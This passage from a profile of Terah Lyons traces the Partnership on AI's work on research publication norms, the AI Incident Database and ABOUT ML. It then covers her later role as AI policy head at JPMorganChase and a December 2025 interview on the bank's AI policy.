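That work began with an argument about OpenAI, which in February 2019 announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the trained model. Many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold it as hype and as a threat to openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

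In early March, PAI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel. They had to decide whether to publish an advance that could be misused, such as a system for generating video or finding software vulnerabilities. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the results. One company's refusal to publish might delay similar work elsewhere by only a few months or years, so the guests found it more realistic to ask what defences people could build in that time. In a survey of 20 researchers, some thought openness was almost always best, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules.

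PAI's staff turned this into a longer project. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* has draft questions for researchers to consider before publishing, such as who might misuse the work, whether they could afford to, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. It also sets out options between full publication and secrecy, such as releasing a system in stages, sharing it only with vetted researchers, or letting people use it through an interface without access to the underlying model.

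Computer security offered a partial model, since people who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker before telling the public. With AI there may be nobody to warn, because realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight rather than a bug that a company can fix.

The main result, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, appeared on 6 May 2021, after Lyons had left. Rosie Campbell of PAI's staff led the project and the writing, and Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was among those who gave feedback. The paper recommends that researchers report what their work contributes and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. The computing power indicates roughly what a malicious group would need to copy the result. A short statement is enough for a small advance, but a breakthrough needs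 a proper discussion.

The other recommendations are for institutions. Research leaders should consider consequences while a project is still an idea, and should praise staff who point out dangers. Conferences should judge how seriously authors have thought about consequences, but decide separately whether a paper is too harmful to publish. This separation is sensible because authors would have a reason to leave out the worst dangers if an honest list could get a paper rejected. Partnership on AI acknowledged other risks in its advice, including a false sense of security and the chance that people who want to cause harm would use a published list of misuses as a guide.

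### The AI Incident Database

In November 2020, PAI launched the AI Incident Database, which collects records of harm that has already happened, whereas publication norms address harm that hasn't happened yet. Its creator, Sean McGregor, was an engineer at the chip company Syntiant and represented the XPRIZE Foundation, a PAI Partner. Horvitz listed the database under safety, but McGregor thanked Jingying Yang and the ABOUT ML documentation project for sponsoring it. Several people, including Catherine Olsson and Roman Yampolskiy, contributed incidents they had already been collecting.

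McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because the field had no collective memory. McGregor's main model was aviation, where airlines and regulators record both accidents, which cause deaths or serious damage, and incidents, which sharply raise the risk of an accident. McGregor partly credited this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The second model was the numbered public list of software vulnerabilities that security teams everywhere use.

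Anyone can submit a link to a published report about an AI failure. The database gives each incident a number and groups all the reports about it, so readers can compare accounts that disagree. Incident 3, for instance, had 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. At launch the database held more than 1,000 reports, all searchable by keyword. A company about to release a translation feature could search for "translate" and find the case of a man arrested after his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". It might then label its machine translations clearly. An engineer working on self-driving cars could learn that a Chinese camera system had flagged a woman for jaywalking because her photograph was on the side of a bus, and add such images to the safety tests.

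The database's design also reflects PAI's politics. McGregor wrote that PAI's mixed board and membership made it hard to issue firm norms. In 2018, for example, a PAI working group briefly considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision of people at all. McGregor called these disagreements both a great weakness of PAI and its greatest asset. The database avoids such disputes by leaving judgement to its users. Incidents have no titles, since companies and nonprofits would struggle to agree on them, and different groups can add their own classifications.

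The comparison with aviation is limited because air-safety records include flight data and expert investigators' findings, while the AI database depends mostly on the press. It therefore misses failures that companies keep quiet, and the number of reports about an incident partly reflects how newsworthy it was. The database is also of little help with a disaster that has no smaller precedent.

Of the three safety projects from Lyons's time, the AI Incident Database has the clearest record of continued use. By 2022 it was operating under a separate body, the Responsible AI Collaborative, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The acknowledgements in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) mention more than 3,300 reports, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names it as one of the two prominent databases of its kind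 still actively maintained.

### Lyons on governments, jobs and power

While PAI worked on these projects, Lyons spoke about who should govern AI, and her main complaint about governments was that they lacked expertise. She told VentureBeat in 2019 that "almost no government is prepared" to make good policy on AI, mostly because officials did not understand the technology well enough. She presented this as a personal view based on her time in the White House.

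Lyons made the same point that June to Thomas Farrar of Chatham House, a London policy institute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Farrar (2019) cited Elon Musk's comparison with seatbelts, which the US government took ten years to require while road deaths mounted, and asked her whether it was too late to regulate AI. "It's not too late… yet," Lyons answered, though she added that in some contexts it might be. She was thinking of systems already making bad decisions about vulnerable people from data taken out of context, and she wanted those communities to have a say.

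Lyons said self-driving vehicles might or might not make truck drivers obsolete, but care work was much harder to automate and would be one of the most available jobs in the United States over the next 10 to 20 years. More than 90 percent of US truck drivers are men, and she doubted that many would move into elder care of their own accord. One group of workers could therefore be left without work even if a country had enough jobs overall. She also said that Japan, with its ageing population, was more welcoming to automation than Europe or the United States.

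Lyons saw diversity as a question of power. She told VentureBeat that fixing the lack of diversity in AI was "a sort of step zero", because it determined who was in the room when people made decisions. Clark had offered a more practical version of the point at the 2018 hearing, suggesting that each public system be tested on the least represented people in the population it would serve.

After Farrar compared AI to climate change as an existential question for humanity, Lyons told him that "technology is not destiny," meaning that policymakers, industry and researchers could still shape the outcome if they worked together. She agreed that a great deal was at stake, but the dangers she described were discrimination, lost work and the misuse of tools in the wrong setting. She did not discuss loss of control over advanced systems in either 2019 interview.

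### What voluntary norms could do about severe risks

Norms had some advantages in these years because they could reach researchers in many countries before any legislature had acted, and they could change as the technology did. Even a short delay in releasing a dangerous system gives other people time to prepare. Lyons argued that companies would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to set, which she said provided accountability "to a certain extent".

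That is plausible when a norm is easy to follow. Adding a paragraph on consequences to a paper takes a researcher an afternoon. Severe risks are different, because the safe choice may be to hold back a valuable product while competitors go ahead. PAI's staff saw this difficulty. In one scenario from PAI's publication project, a laboratory delays a release to work on safeguards, and a rival uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. In another, a company keeps its work secret for commercial reasons and calls this responsible. PAI could bring rivals together to discuss such cases, but it had no power to inspect their systems or make anyone wait, and it had even less influence over developers that had never joined.

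AI research also lacked an agreed scale of danger. The publication project suggested that AI might adopt something like the system in biology, where laboratories take stricter precautions as the organisms they handle become more dangerous. In May 2021, Partnership on AI still listed sorting AI research by risk as work to be done. Without such a scale, member companies had no common test for when a system was too dangerous to release.

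## Departure and later roles, 2020–2026

Lyons and Horvitz announced her departure on 16 December 2020. It took effect on 31 January 2021, about three years and three months after PAI announced her appointment. Lyons wrote that she was leaving "to pursue a new opportunity and to take time for personal commitments", and neither she nor Horvitz gave any other reason. Horvitz said she would share her plans later.

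Horvitz credited Lyons with taking PAI "into the air and on the first leg of its journey". Several of the projects he counted among the achievements of her tenure were unfinished, and her successor had to complete them. PAI published its guidance on responsible publication and the ABOUT ML reference document in 2021, and the labour programme's guidelines on sharing AI's economic gains in 2023.

Lyons's successor was Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation and PAI Partner. Finlay had founded CIFAR's programme on AI and society and had sat on PAI's board since early 2020. She became acting executive director in February 2021 while the board ran an international search. In October the board unanimously appointed her chief executive, as Horvitz wrote in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*.

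### PAI after Lyons

In her farewell message, Lyons wrote that PAI had moved "from an experiment in multi-stakeholder design to a lasting institution". This was largely a prediction, because PAI was four years old and had had only one director. So far she has been right. Finlay still runs PAI in 2026, its tenth year, and all the founding companies are still members. The board has also changed hands without obvious trouble. According to PAI, Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, took over as chair from Jerremy Holland of Apple in 2026.

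PAI's membership changed little at first. It had passed 100 Partners in 2019, but its October 2021 press release on Finlay's appointment put the number at "nearly 100". Membership later grew, and PAI's *Our Partners* gives a total of 142. PAI announced six more Partners in September 2026 and eight in October, so if none left in the meantime, it now has about 156.

Several organisations that joined Partnership on AI in its early years are missing from the full member list in its *Annual Report 2025*, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, NVIDIA, Samsung and the New York Times. PAI gives no reasons, and some may have let their membership lapse. But Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported efforts to ban facial recognition, the issue that contributed to Access Now's departure in 2020. PAI seems to have been better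 at keeping companies than its most confrontational nonprofits, though the American Civil Liberties Union and Upturn are still listed.

The list also omits Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers, although OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are members. It includes Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, so PAI again has a member from China, though not a large technology company like Baidu.

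### What became of the Incident Database and ABOUT ML

The AI Incident Database continued outside PAI, under the Responsible AI Collaborative. PAI still reasonably claims the launch as an achievement, but it can't take credit for most of the database's growth since then. The need for such records has also grown. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* reports 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024, though some of that rise could reflect better reporting rather than more failures.

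ABOUT ML did less well. PAI followed the 2021 reference document with three pilots in 2022 to examine how organisations documented their AI systems. The participants were the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, the accounting software company Intuit, and Biologit, which makes software for monitoring drug safety. None was among the large AI developers whose researchers had proposed the original documentation formats. The White House cited the project in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.

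The Partnership on AI's anniversary timeline has no entry for ABOUT ML after 2022. The project also does not appear in the 2025 annual report or among the research areas on PAI's current website. It has probably ended as an active programme, although PAI does not appear to have announced this and the reference document is still available.

ABOUT ML was meant to make it routine for developers to disclose details of their AI systems, but the lack of transparency has got worse. Stanford HAI found that the most capable systems are now also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. It is hard to blame PAI alone, since commercial competition gave companies a strong reason to disclose less, but a voluntary standard was evidently not enough to stop them.

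PAI's work on publication norms has a somewhat better record. According to the timeline, Meta cited it in 2022 when releasing OPT-175B, a large language model. This is a named example of a member company using the work, which Lyons could not offer her critics in 2020, though the citation doesn't prove that the norms changed what Meta released or how.

PAI itself now accepts that evidence is the weak point. In July 2026, nearly six years after Access Now resigned over the lack of visible change at member companies, PAI announced a scheme for tracking progress. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Finlay said. "What it lacks is proof." Organisations will record on a public website what they are doing about responsible AI and what has come of it, and PAI will publish an annual assessment of whether those actions produce real results. The website relies on what organisations choose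 to submit, so the scheme's value will depend mostly on how hard PAI presses them in its annual assessment.

### Between PAI and the bank

Lyons's published biographies list two jobs from the years after she left the Partnership. They give no start dates, but both jobs came before January 2024. She was executive in residence at Zetta Venture Partners, an investment firm that backs young AI companies, where she worked with founders applying AI to climate science, materials science and synthetic biology, according to a 2025 biography for a National Fair Housing Alliance event. She was also senior adviser on AI and geopolitics at Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on international affairs. The biographies do not identify the "new opportunity" she mentioned on leaving.

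She also took on several advisory roles, most of them related to her earlier work in government and at PAI. Her website lists her as an adviser to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies make decisions. She advises it on agencies' own use of AI, which the 2016 White House report also covered. She sits on the boards of several nonprofits, including the Tech Talent Project.

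Two of the roles are at Stanford University. Lyons served on a study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project in which experts assess the state of the field and its effects on society. Her website still lists this role as current, but Stanford HAI's profile lists it as past. The profile is more likely to be right, because each panel is formed to write a single report.

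Lyons is still on the steering committee of the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, investment, policy and public opinion that grew out of the same study. Stanford HAI (2026) named her as a continuing member in January, and the report published in April gives her affiliation as JPMorgan Chase. Jack Clark, who testified beside her in 2018, is also on the committee. The report does not list Lyons as a contributor to any chapter, so its findings aren't evidence of her own opinions.

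### JPMorganChase

In January 2024 Lyons joined JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States, as a managing director and global head of AI policy. MIT Technology Review's biography describes the job as setting the bank's strategy and public position on AI policy and dealing with outsiders on the subject. She is on the management teams of both government relations, which deals with lawmakers and regulators, and the office of the chief data and analytics officer, which is responsible for data and AI inside the bank.

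Her title later expanded to global head of AI and data policy. A few pages, including one from PAI, have "data privacy" instead, probably by mistake, since JPMorganChase's *Our Team* page and her own website both have "policy". The bank's page, from 2026, also lists her as a contributing expert at its Center for Geopolitics, which advises clients on international risks. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that she had changed jobs.

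### The December 2025 interview

Lyons set out the bank's position on AI policy in December 2025, in an interview for the newsletter of the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks. The same issue promotes the group's lobbying, with an opening note in which Amanda Eversole, the group's president, described her testimony to a House subcommittee in favour of reviewing bank capital rules. The setting was friendly, and most questions were about what AI could do for the bank's staff and customers.

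Lyons said that the bank wanted "to avoid a fragmented framework that could hinder innovation". It preferred clear guardrails for responsible use alongside existing rules, and supported a "pro-innovation policy approach" that would leave the private sector free to develop the technology. She did not say what the guardrails should be or who was causing the fragmentation. In American debates, the complaint usually refers to states passing different AI laws, all of which a bank operating nationwide would have to follow.

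She was more specific about the bank's own practice, saying that every use of AI goes through a review. More than 200,000 employees use the bank's general system, LLM Suite, for tasks such as summarising documents and preparing for meetings. For high-risk decisions such as whether to give someone credit, the bank relies on "highly constrained, proprietary models where every action is transparent and traceable".

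This is a sensible division. A mistake in a briefing memo is usually easy to catch, but a faulty credit model can lead a lender to reject thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern. US law also requires lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, which is difficult when nobody understands how the model works. The word "proprietary" leaves open who can examine the model, though. It can be transparent to the bank's own staff, and perhaps to its regulators, but closed to applicants and independent researchers.

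### How this compares with the PAI years

The bank's preference for existing rules resembles public comments that the White House received in 2016. The case for relying on existing rules is stronger for banks than for most businesses, because regulators already supervise banks closely. The description of the credit models is similar to PAI's 2019 study of risk-assessment tools, in which PAI called for records that would let others reproduce a result. But PAI had also told policymakers that they could decline to use such tools at all, an option not mentioned for credit in the interview.

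The larger change is in whose interests come first. When the Partnership on AI expanded its membership in 2018, it spoke of bringing organised labour into discussions about jobs and involving under-represented communities in how AI is built and used. Lyons's main worries in 2018 and 2019 were harm to vulnerable people, lost work and governments that did not understand the technology. In the 2025 interview, she described AI as making employees more productive and giving customers faster, more personal service. She did not mention discrimination or job losses, and the regulatory danger she described was rules that hold back innovation.

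The 2025 interview is good evidence of what JPMorganChase wanted, but it is weak evidence of Lyons's own beliefs and does not show that she had changed her mind. She was speaking for her employer and used "we" and "our" throughout. At the 2018 hearing she had separated PAI's position from her personal view when she guessed at the timing of more general AI, but she made no such distinction in 2025. Only one of the five interview questions dealt with safeguards, and none dealt with job losses or bias.

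In February 2026, PAI and JPMorganChase, by then a PAI Partner, arranged a forum in New York on how large companies should govern their use of AI, ahead of a government summit in India. Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Forum* lists Lyons, Finlay and the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, among the speakers. Companies that use AI rather than build it have become a bigger part of PAI's work and now have their own programme. An executive from another bank, Capital One, is now a vice-chair of PAI's board.

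In the Partnership on AI's announcement of the event, Lyons offered the financial sector's experience of "risk management and regulatory compliance" as a blueprint for other industries. That model is more demanding than the one she had run at PAI. Banks manage risk carefully in part because government examiners can inspect their records and order changes, powers that PAI has never had over its members.
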